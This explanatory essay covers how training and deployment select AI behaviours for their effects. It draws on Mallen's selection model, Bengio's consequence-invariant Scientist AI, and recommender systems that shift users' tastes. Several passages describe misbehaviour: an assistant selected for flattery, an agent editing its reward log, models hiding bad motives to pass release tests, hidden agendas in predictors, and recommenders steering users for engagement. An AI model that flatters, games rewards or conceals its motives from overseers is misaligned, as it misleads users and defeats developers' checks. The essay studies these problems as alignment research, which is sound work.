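*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen, December 2025) applies similar reasoning to computations inside a model. Mallen calls a computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern. One example might be a circuit that makes praise more likely when a writer sounds nervous. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's actions, which researchers might estimate by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of those actions change. Mallen's central principle is that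 a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected.

Mallen draws a graph of causes and effects to work out which patterns will do so. His example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both, and a higher reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence in deployment. That influence can have further consequences, such as long-run power. Any point on the graph could be a pattern's aim, and one can trace whether pursuing that aim would increase the pattern's influence.

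Training can select for an aim even when achieving that aim doesn't directly cause the selection. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. Whether training favors this aim depends on what the agent can do. If its best option is to pass more tests, the reward used in training rises along with the logged number, and the aim gains influence. If the agent can edit the log file without changing the training reward, the aim gains nothing.

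If the writing assistant trains only on a fixed set of examples, its graph has no path from its deployed replies to a pattern's later influence. Patterns gain influence by helping to predict the examples. Once the developer trains on replies that users kept, the graph has a path from a flattering reply, through the user's click and the next dataset, back to the pattern that produced the flattery. The three-part test amounts to checking that such a path exists and that its overall effect is positive.

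Many motives can lead to equally successful behaviour. Mallen uses the term "implicit priors" for the considerations other than success that affect which motives develop. One is the habits a model has from pre-training. Another is simplicity, which may favour a single general aim over many separate habits. A third is speed, which may favour the habits because they require less reasoning. He also includes the argument that AIs with long-term aims of their own are likely because many different aims would lead them to cooperate with training. A commenter objected that counting aims in this way is invalid without an account of which solutions neural networks tend to find. For an assistant with a lot of pre-training and only a little feedback from users, the habits from pre-training probably matter most.

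The essay's most serious omission is reflection. Oliver Habryka commented that he expected reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause. He also expected motives to change during deployment, especially as AIs gained better memory, continual learning and communication between copies.

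If an AI changes its own values by thinking about them, the change falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, unless it also changes retention. The three-part test could then correctly identify selection but explain little of what the system ends up doing.

### Selection for an effect and aiming at it

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions had different consequences. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The mouse finds the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right, and 30% if it tries to go left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has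 a chance to learn this, it will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

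This suggests two experiments on the writing assistant. In the first, the developer arranges for users to dislike flattery, then lets the usual retraining run. If the assistant flatters less because flattering replies now retain fewer users, the training process was selecting for effects. In the second, the developer keeps the parameters fixed and tells the assistant in its prompt that flattery now drives users away. An assistant that flatters in order to keep users would then have a reason to stop, unlike one that flatters out of habit.

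A language model can respond to new information without retraining, so it could still pursue an aim with its parameters frozen. This makes the second experiment possible. But the result could be ambiguous, because an assistant might also stop flattering if it took the remark as an instruction.

A model that pursues a grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, Apollo Research's method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. This measures what a model aims at, whereas a developer's records of what it kept and rewarded are evidence about what training selects for.

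A system can also adapt to a change in its influence without being selected for that influence. If the lender's borrowers reacted less strongly to its forecast, so that the default rate was 0.3 + 0.3p, retraining would settle at about 0.43 instead of 0.6. This adaptation seems to satisfy the short definition of an agent, even though no forecast was ever favored because of the defaults it caused. Kenton and colleagues' formal procedure includes cutting the links between an output and its consequences, which would help distinguish the two here. If borrowers never saw the forecast, retraining would still follow the default rate, so its adaptation does not depend on influencing them.

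### Hard cases

Pre-training on a web that contains earlier models' text selects for effects to the extent that readers' reactions determine what ends up online. If people posted model outputs without filtering them, there would be no such selection, but Ferbach and colleagues see strong evidence that people have curated much of the synthetic data on the web. Some selection is therefore likely, though other text dilutes it. For example, if the writing assistant's posted replies supply 1% of the examples from which a new model learns to comment on drafts, and users are twice as likely to post a flattering reply as a plain one, flattery rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the first round.

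The new model may also belong to another company, in which case the behaviour spreads to a competitor's model while the original assistant stays the same. Some of the effects that a behaviour leaves on the web don't favour it. If flattery provokes many critical articles, a successor trained on them might learn to flatter less, or it might learn that AI assistants flatter people.

Training a model to imitate only those of its replies that received a thumbs-up is a much clearer case. It meets all three conditions as long as the replies vary and affect whether users click thumbs-up, even if the developer calls the process supervised fine-tuning. Training on highly rated answers that people wrote on a forum is different, though the training code could be identical. The model may learn to write what forum voters like, but the votes selected among human writers' answers, not its own. That changes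 if the model's answers begin to appear on the forum and the developer collects the votes again.

An A/B test between two checkpoints is one round of selection with two parents. Suppose one checkpoint flatters in 10% of its replies and the other in 15%, and the second wins. The average rises from 12.5% to 15%, and a calculation based on the result alone would attribute all 2.5 percentage points to selection. But the checkpoints probably differ in many other ways, and the extra flattery may not have contributed to the win.

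Using expected retention gives a more cautious answer. If the extra flattery raised the second checkpoint's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the expected rise is half a percentage point. So although one test can put flattery under selection, the developer would need many tests, or checkpoints that differ only in flattery, to establish that flattery was the reason for the result.

Release decisions may favour different motives than training does. Mallen gives the example of developers who offer an AI a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour to see whether it accepts. An AI that wants only reward will accept and may not be released as a result, while one that wants to influence what happens after release has a reason to refuse. Tests meant to remove bad motives could therefore favour AIs that are better at hiding them, if developers have no other way to tell the difference.

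When a forecaster trains on resolved questions it influenced, whether the training selects for effects depends on which forecasts it scores. Suppose the lender again tries forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65, each on half of its borrowers. If it fits one new forecast to all the outcomes, it gets the average default rate, 0.60, and stays there. If it instead rewards each published forecast for its accuracy, the 0.65 forecasts score better and the lender raises its forecast. Only the second method selects for effects, although both use the same records and squared error.

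Reinforcement learning would not necessarily create this pressure. Once the lender knew the outcomes, it could have a model that did not know them make new, unpublished forecasts about the same borrowers. Those forecasts could not affect anyone, so rewarding accuracy would again lead to 0.60, even though earlier forecasts had helped cause the defaults. If the lender instead kept only the most accurate published forecasts and trained a model to imitate them, it would be selecting for effects without reinforcement learning.

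Kenton and colleagues describe a less direct route. To stop a recommender from changing its users' opinions, designers might reward it for the clicks that a user model predicts instead of actual clicks. But if they fit the user model to past behaviour, its predictions reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations. The recommender's policy will then depend on how people change, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. A forecaster trained purely by imitation could serve as the user model. Even if its own outputs never came under selection, a second system that optimised its actions against those forecasts could learn to steer people.

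Selection can also act on a frozen model that has a shared memory. Suppose many copies of the writing assistant read and write the same store of notes, and a tenth of the notes contain the advice to open with praise. Users stay longer when a reply opens with praise, so sessions that follow this advice have time to save it twice, while other sessions save their advice once. If each round's notes replace the old ones, the share of notes with the praise advice rises to 18% after one round. Every copy that reads the store then flatters more often, although the model's parameters haven't changed.

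Mallen calls such notes memes and describes their spread as cultural selection. He thinks this kind of process helps explain episodes such as the chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" persona. Selection here acts on the deployed system, which includes the notes, but not on the parameters. When a commenter asked about AIs that keep learning while in use, Mallen suggested asking which patterns have influence at a particular time during deployment, then tracing the causes of that influence as before.

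Copies may also change the notes when rewriting them, much as Nettle's singers changed their songs. If half of the notes recommending praise lost that advice in rewriting, their share would fall from 10% to about 9% in the first round, despite selection in their favour. A developer who looked only at the totals would see praise becoming slightly less common. To find out that users were rewarding it, she would need to know which notes each session had read, how long the user stayed and what the session wrote back.

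## Training a predictor so that its effects never count

In consequence-invariant training, no update to a model or choice between models depends on the effects of deployed predictions. This keeps the model from being selected for its effects, but the developer must give up user ratings, live tests and every other way of rewarding outputs that worked. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way could describe its own effects without favouring any of them.

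Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced the design as Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They contrasted it with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which raises its reward by changing the world. A Scientist AI can lower its loss only by changing its own parameters, because its dataset stays fixed during training. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot follow a plan that depends on remembering earlier answers.

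The predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, which comes from updating a prior P₀ on n fixed records. The training loss J is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. Most of the records state that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company made the claim, and the predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe.

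### What the training rule forbids

Under this rule, the loss, the updates and the choice of checkpoints may not favour or penalise a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired.

The lender from the earlier examples therefore could not reward forecasts that led to fewer defaults, or rank predictors by the profits they brought in. It also could not keep the checkpoint with the lowest error on loans made after it published its forecasts, because that would favour the forecast of 1.0 and so push more borrowers into default.

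Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, as a symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability, and let σQ be the predictor whose answers are rearranged to match. A loss is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

The training updates must have the same symmetry. Suppose that two predictors fit the data equally well, but deploying the first makes future A more likely, while deploying the second makes an equally probable future B more likely. A loss that scores the first predictor better because it leads to A would score the second better if A and B were swapped, which violates the symmetry. The posterior Pₙ has this symmetry because swapping futures that the prior treats alike doesn't change the evidence.

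In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The true chance of a move up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between ¼ and ¾. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by publishing ¾ whenever the number is lower and ¼ whenever it is higher, and every forecast would be accurate. The symmetry rules this out, because a predictor that publishes ¾ at +5 must publish ¼ at −5, which pushes the number away from 10.

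A predictor that pulls the number towards 0 has the required symmetry, so the rule permits it. Many futures that people care about have no obvious mirror image. The paper does not analyse how much protection remains when symmetries are scarce, or explain exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule about training signals. For now, a developer can check whether her training code follows the plain rule, but she would struggle to confirm the symmetry by testing a finished model.

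### Predicting its own effects

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a published answer as an intervention, written do(·), meaning that someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. An analyst who sees that the lender published a high forecast has evidence that the borrowers were already in trouble. If she sets the forecast herself, she learns nothing about their past, but she can still ask how the forecast will affect them. Developers could teach the predictor this distinction by including in the dataset small staged cases where a forecast affects its own outcome.

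In the lender example, the predictor would estimate the default rate under do(published forecast = p) for any p, and its training would not reward it for favoring one p over another.

Something other than the predictor must then choose p, and in this design it is a scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor. The scaffold searches for a forecast that remains correct after publication, which for the lender is 0.6. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run had three such values, so the scaffold would need a written, auditable rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. A counterfactual oracle avoids this choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

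The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the harm is a borrower's default, publishing 0.6 raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. A guardrail set to block anything that triples the odds would withhold the forecast. Consequences therefore influence what the system releases, but through a threshold that people chose and can inspect.

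### Why training should rarely produce a dangerous predictor

A consequence-invariant loss does not guarantee a safe predictor, because training passes through many imperfect predictors on its way to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor has three premises.

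The first is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, so a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger at one step after another. The argument does not cover harms that a single accidental error could cause.

The paper also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. Two predictors can be equally far from the posterior but make very different errors, and most patterns of error would not help any particular plan. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before a severe harm occurs. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

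Finally, training must not concentrate on the rare dangerous predictors. Gradient descent favours some predictors over others with the same loss, but without a training signal from the predictions' consequences, it could favour dangerous ones only by accident, for instance if they were easier to reach.

Together these give the bound

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands of loss and define R_shell as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is a short averaging over the bands, so the bound is useful only if the product of R_shell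 and C_bad is small.

The system also needs a guardrail that would be adequate if the predictor were perfect. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by up to 0.05. If 100 such increases add up to 5, they multiply the odds by about 148, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate assumption.

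### How rare are the dangerous ones?

Nobody has measured either factor. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none. The low-loss bands matter most and are the hardest to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's.

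The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ should carry little weight. The paper calls its inputs illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. For example, a predictor that underrates the danger of emotional dependence may misjudge all 10,000 turns for that reason. If 1% of predictors had this fault, R_shell would be at least 0.01. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound would then be 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

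A hidden goal inside the network would be another shared cause. The paper argues that such a goal must still produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare and reduces accuracy on the safety questions in training. But this argument relies on counting patterns of answers, and one compact mechanism can generate a very long pattern.

Bengio and colleagues gave a better answer to that objection in the 2025 paper, because they counted the length of the mechanism's description. They argued that adding an agenda to a theory of the world takes extra bits, and that the prior halves the theory's probability for each one. Ten bits make the theory 1,024 times less likely. An elaborate agenda would need many more, and even 100 bits would make the theory about 10³⁰ times less likely. However, the estimate depends on what the predictor already contains. To explain human behaviour, it must represent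 people who deceive others, and reusing that representation might take few additional bits.

Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. According to the 2026 paper, its design solves this problem only partly, because some internal representations may never be expressed in words. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

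### Goals copied from human text

Cutting the feedback path does not remove goals that come from the training data. A language model that imitates people may infer from a prompt that the writer has a certain goal and produce text that serves it, even if its outputs have never influenced its training.

Labelling the records is meant to prevent this. When the dataset records that someone said the Earth is flat, training makes the predictor consider a flat Earth as one possible explanation of the remark and estimate how likely it is. The speaker's beliefs or social group might also explain the remark. The predictor then has to account for the speaker's motives, and users ask it about the world instead of asking it to continue the conversation.

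This is a sensible reply, but the labelling it relies on does not yet fully exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They also assume that the predictor understands the difference between claims and facts, and they propose testing this, for example by checking whether its answers stay consistent when someone paraphrases or translates a question.

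The argument also holds only if the predictor is trained from scratch. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective would lose the mathematical guarantees, though he thought it worth trying. The first practical versions may well use fine-tuning, which is cheaper. They would start from a model that has already learned to imitate people, so evidence of their honesty would have to come from experiments.

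### What returns in the next training run

The dataset is fixed only for one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the outcomes of deployed predictions and add them to a larger dataset for the next run. They answer the worry that a predictor might manipulate this future data by pointing out that the current run cannot reward it for doing so.

The labelling offers some further protection. An ordinary successor would imitate the flattering replies that users repost, but a Scientist AI would treat them as evidence that people repost flattery, which gives it no reason to flatter anyone.

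Selection can still return when a forecast prevents the creation of records that would correct it. Ignoring the effect of forecasts on interest, suppose a lender serves many groups of borrowers, each with a true default rate of 30%. The early records cover four borrowers per group, and the lender stops lending to any group with a forecast of 50% or more. By chance, at least two of the four default in 35% of the groups. A predictor that uses the observed default rate as its forecast gives those groups an average forecast of 57%. They get no more loans, so no new records correct their forecasts. In the other groups, a large batch of new loans brings the forecasts to about 30%. The average forecast across all groups therefore rises from 30% to 39%.

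No run in this example rewards a forecast for its effects, but the process still passes the three-part test for selection. Forecasts vary, high ones stop the lending, and without new loans the high forecasts persist while low ones get corrected. An exact Bayesian posterior with a sound prior would allow for bad luck in such small samples and stay right on average. The paper's framework includes variables that indicate which records someone collected, so the posterior can take this into account. A network that only approximates the posterior might fail to do so. The lender could reduce the problem by making a few loans at random, whatever the forecast.

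The bound measures rarity among randomly initialised networks, so it also matters how the next run starts. If a developer saves money by continuing from the last predictor, the new run starts with whatever faults that predictor already had, and she cannot simply apply the bound again.

### Who chooses the predictor

The training rule applies to the developer's code, but customers can still choose among finished products. If two companies both follow the rule and the more reassuring predictor outsells the other, reassuring predictions become more common because of their effect on buyers. The company that made that predictor may then reuse the same prior and data.

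The design weakens this pressure but doesn't remove it. Companies with the same prior and dataset would train towards the same posterior, so customers would have little variation to choose from. But companies will differ in their data, in how closely they approach the posterior and especially in their scaffolds. Customers annoyed by refusals may prefer the product with the loosest guardrail. An auditor can at least read the guardrail's threshold, which is easier than finding a preference spread through a network's parameters.

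Developers also have good reasons to act on consequences. A company that withdraws a predictor because it hurt people, and keeps another that drew no complaints, is selecting predictors by their effects, and most people would want it to. Lu and Bengio place the predictor inside a larger system of controls that records incidents, human corrections and outcomes, partly to support continuing improvement. Engineers can use those records to change the scaffold without breaking the rule, but if they use them to choose the next predictor, the effects of past predictions again influence the model.

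The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. These failures could arise in the scaffold, for example, because it can use the predictor's forecasts to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues agree that the combined system may be agentic even if the predictor is not, and leave its safety to later work.

### The cost of giving up live feedback

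LawZero presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That may be true for a given dataset, but a developer who follows the rule gives up a source of improvement that competitors can use. Dong and colleagues expect learning from deployment to become "essential for the next stage" of language models, because users bring tasks that no developer could prepare in advance.

In experiments with small text games, one round of learning from play raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sokoban from 7.5% to 21.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% on Frozen Lake. With raw records of play instead of the lessons the model had written for itself, the Sokoban rate reached only 7.8%.

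A Scientist AI could not train in this loop, because Bengio and colleagues exclude on-policy learning, in which a model trains on feedback from its own current behaviour. It could still use the same games as evidence in a later training run. Bengio said in the interview that the predictor could learn from records of any agent's actions and their results. It would learn that a certain move ends in a hole, and a scaffold with the goal of winning could use that prediction to choose another move. A Scientist AI may therefore be able to recover much of the knowledge in deployment data.

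Fast adaptation is harder to recover. A product that learns continuously can adapt to a new task within days, while developers must collect and label a new dataset before they can train a consequence-invariant predictor on it. Bengio expects methods for continual learning to help, but the existing guarantee assumes training from scratch, which is expensive to repeat. Training a predictor as capable as another company's agent, only to monitor that agent, would roughly double the total compute used for training.

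The rule also prevents a company from training the predictor to improve customer retention. The writing assistant's makers could learn from their logs that beginners often leave after harsh criticism, but they could not train the predictor to give higher estimates of a draft's quality for that reason. They would have to make any adjustments for retaining beginners in the scaffold, where an auditor could see them. For a company that competes on retention, this may be the rule's biggest drawback.

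## Recommender systems and the users they change

Social networks, video sites and online shops regularly retrain their models on how people reacted to what the previous model showed them, which is the opposite of consequence-invariant training.

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, and a ranking rule puts the items with the highest predictions at the top of the page, where people are most likely to see them. The company logs the resulting clicks and trains the next model on them. Real systems predict more than clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at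 least two minutes.

The click model learns by imitation, since it only has to fit the recorded clicks. The ranking rule then uses the model's predictions to choose items that will get the next click. This doesn't settle whether anything in the loop also favours changing the user, which is hard to tell from logs alone.

### Three changes that look alike in the logs

If users of a video site click on 30% of both the political and the cooking videos they see, a ranking that gives politics 80% of the slots will also give it 80% of the clicks. A model that estimates preferences from click counts alone will then score politics higher, although users like both equally. Dividing clicks by showings fixes this if the site has shown enough cooking videos to measure their click rate.

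The mix of users can also change. Suppose half the users click on 50% of political videos and the other half on 10%, which again averages 30%. If half the less interested group leaves, the average rises to about 37%, though nobody's taste has changed. It would rise by the same amount if everyone stayed and each person came to like politics a little more.

To tell the last two cases apart, the company would have to follow the same people over time. It could also show a few users a random selection to reveal what the ranking had hidden. In Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, the audience and its interests changed together. Real products may well combine all three effects.

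### Narrower behaviour without new tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) isolated the effect of biased logs by simulating users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each of 100 users picked one item. Users had a good idea of what they would enjoy but favoured items near the top of the list. Four of the recommenders used common methods, such as promoting popular items. A fifth ranked items at random, and a sixth had exact data on how much each user would enjoy every item.

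Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in their choices with the overlap under the all-knowing recommender. When the models trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above that level and soon fell back. When the models retrained at every step, the overlap rose above that level under all four common methods and kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who lost the most enjoyment generally became the most like the users they were paired with.

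The comparison is flawed because the models that trained once had 50 steps of behaviour to learn from before they made any recommendations, while the retrained models had only ten. Having less initial data may explain some of the difference. But in a preliminary test, reweighting the log to correct for past recommendations reduced the overlap and raised enjoyment, which suggests that biased data caused much of the harm.

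A more recent simulation shows how easily one can blame a recommender for its users' habits. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years of choices under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They also varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone.

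In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, each person's consumption became steadily more concentrated on a few favourites at every adoption rate, even zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. They attribute this to the feedback loop, but habit is enough to cause it, because simulated users who choose alone take 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular.

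Comparing results across adoption rates at the end of the two years is a better test of the recommender's effect. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations consumed a wider variety than those who relied on them less. On Amazon the difference was small, but demand across all customers became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and 1 when a single product takes all the sales, rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In this simulation, the recommender mainly affected which products everybody bought, and the narrowing of individuals' consumption over time needs another explanation.

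### Interests that reinforce themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate users whose interests change. For about half of the items, a user's interest rises by a small, item-specific amount when she clicks and falls by the same amount when she sees the item and doesn't click. For the other half, these effects are reversed. Her chance of clicking rises with her interest and is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1.

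If each click adds 0.01, about the largest step in the simulation, an item at 1 gains on average

0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0046

each time she sees it. The gain grows as her interest grows. After roughly 390 showings her interest reaches 4, and she clicks 98% of the time. An item that starts at −1 typically slides equally far in the other direction.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if their distance from where they started grows without limit. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions. For example, it is enough that the change in interest at each step has a maximum size, that interest above some level tends to rise by at least a fixed amount, and that interest below some level tends to fall by at least that amount.

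Under these conditions, the recommender controls only how fast a user's interests shift. Jiang and colleagues simulated a site that showed five of its 100 items at a time. Random recommendations shifted interests slowly, and recommendations based on the user's current interests shifted them faster. Interests shifted fastest when the recommender was given the rate at which the user's interest in each item would grow and always showed the items with the highest rates. This recommender also got the most clicks over the long run.

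The best remedies they found were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. But adding a little noise to the recommender that was given users' current interests made the problem worse, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster.

This runaway growth assumes that clicking increases interest, at least for some items. If exposure instead pulls interest back towards a fixed level, as when people tire of a subject, interest settles down. Determining which description fits a real user requires empirical evidence beyond the theorem.

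### Why a longer horizon gives a reason to shift tastes

Let r(u, a) be the expected engagement when a user with tastes u sees item a. A recommender that cares only about the next click chooses the item with the highest r(uₜ, a) for her current tastes uₜ. One that optimises long-run engagement maximises

r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(u_T, a_T),

where each uₜ₊₁ depends on the item aₜ that she has just seen. An item can now earn its place through the clicks it makes possible later.

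Suppose a woman clicks on 40% of cooking videos and 30% of celebrity gossip videos. Each gossip video she sees raises her click rate for gossip by five percentage points, up to 70%, while cooking videos have no such effect. The one-step recommender always shows her cooking videos, which yields an average of four clicks per ten videos. Showing her ten gossip videos instead would yield an average of 5.2. The two strategies yield the same average number of clicks over five videos, and gossip yields more over any longer period.

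A one-step recommender, trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation, can still change users' tastes. If cooking videos made a user keener on cooking, she might watch more of them later, but the training objective would not include that later viewing. An outer loop that keeps whichever version of the recommender retains the most users after a month would favor versions that change tastes in ways that improve retention.

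In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to compare a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement with a one-step recommender. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes pointed towards 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also shifted their tastes towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The long-run recommender drove users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The one-step recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

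Carroll and colleagues then judged each recommender's choices by the tastes users had started with and by those they would have developed under random recommendations. They treated both as "safe" reference points. The penalised recommenders in the table had to do well on these measures as well as on current engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement under users' current tastes | Under their initial tastes | Under tastes formed by random recommendations |
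|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by showing people things that their original selves would, on balance, not have wanted. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is more than the slight drop the paper describes. The penalized recommender's engagement was only 8% below that of the ordinary one-step recommender.

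A real company can't observe users' tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, to infer users' tastes and forecast how a new recommender would change them. A penalised recommender trained on these forecasts scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, close to the 16.05 scored by one trained directly on the simulated users. The forecasts overestimated the unpenalised long-run recommender's score as 8.91, when its true score was 6.33, but they still ranked it below the penalised one.

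This is good evidence that the method can work before deployment, when a company still has time to choose another recommender. It doesn't show how strongly real feeds shift tastes, because the experimenters designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. The method also needs a reasonably accurate model of how people choose items given their tastes, and someone has to decide which changes count as safe. For example, a person who discovers opera through a recommender has moved away from both reference points, but the change may be harmless.

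### What studies of real feeds can show

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023 with 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to request the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

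The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17). Readers liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological political posts (0.18).

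Both sets of posts came from the same person's account at the same time, so differences between people can't explain the gap. The accounts people chose to follow can't fully explain it either, and the ratings suggest that the ranking wasn't simply giving readers the political content they wanted. But the audit captured a single moment, so it can't show whether anyone's tastes changed. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced whom people followed.

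Ranking a feed by what users say they want can also narrow it. When Milli and colleagues reordered the roughly 20 posts this way, anger and hostility fell, mostly because posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out.

Another approach is to use automated accounts, which have no preferences of their own. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, such accounts began by following either left-leaning or right-leaning sources on Twitter. Those that started on the right stayed there, while those that started on the left drifted towards the centre and began to spread more conservative content. The bots had no opinions to change, so the drift must have come from the platform and the accounts around them, although in a human user's log it would look like a change of mind.

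For years, people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extremist videos. Milli and colleagues cite later studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These findings suggest that existing demand may explain the viewing, but tracing a viewer's last step before reaching a channel can't rule out that older recommendations helped create that demand.

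Randomised experiments deal with that problem better, at least for opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

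Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects it had already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment tested switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off.

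Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

The asymmetry probably arose because people started following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after it was turned off. If so, the Meta result is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it first appears, because nearly everyone in such a study has already used the algorithm for years. Milli and colleagues' comparison is also harder to interpret, since a chronological feed may still contain accounts that an algorithm once suggested.

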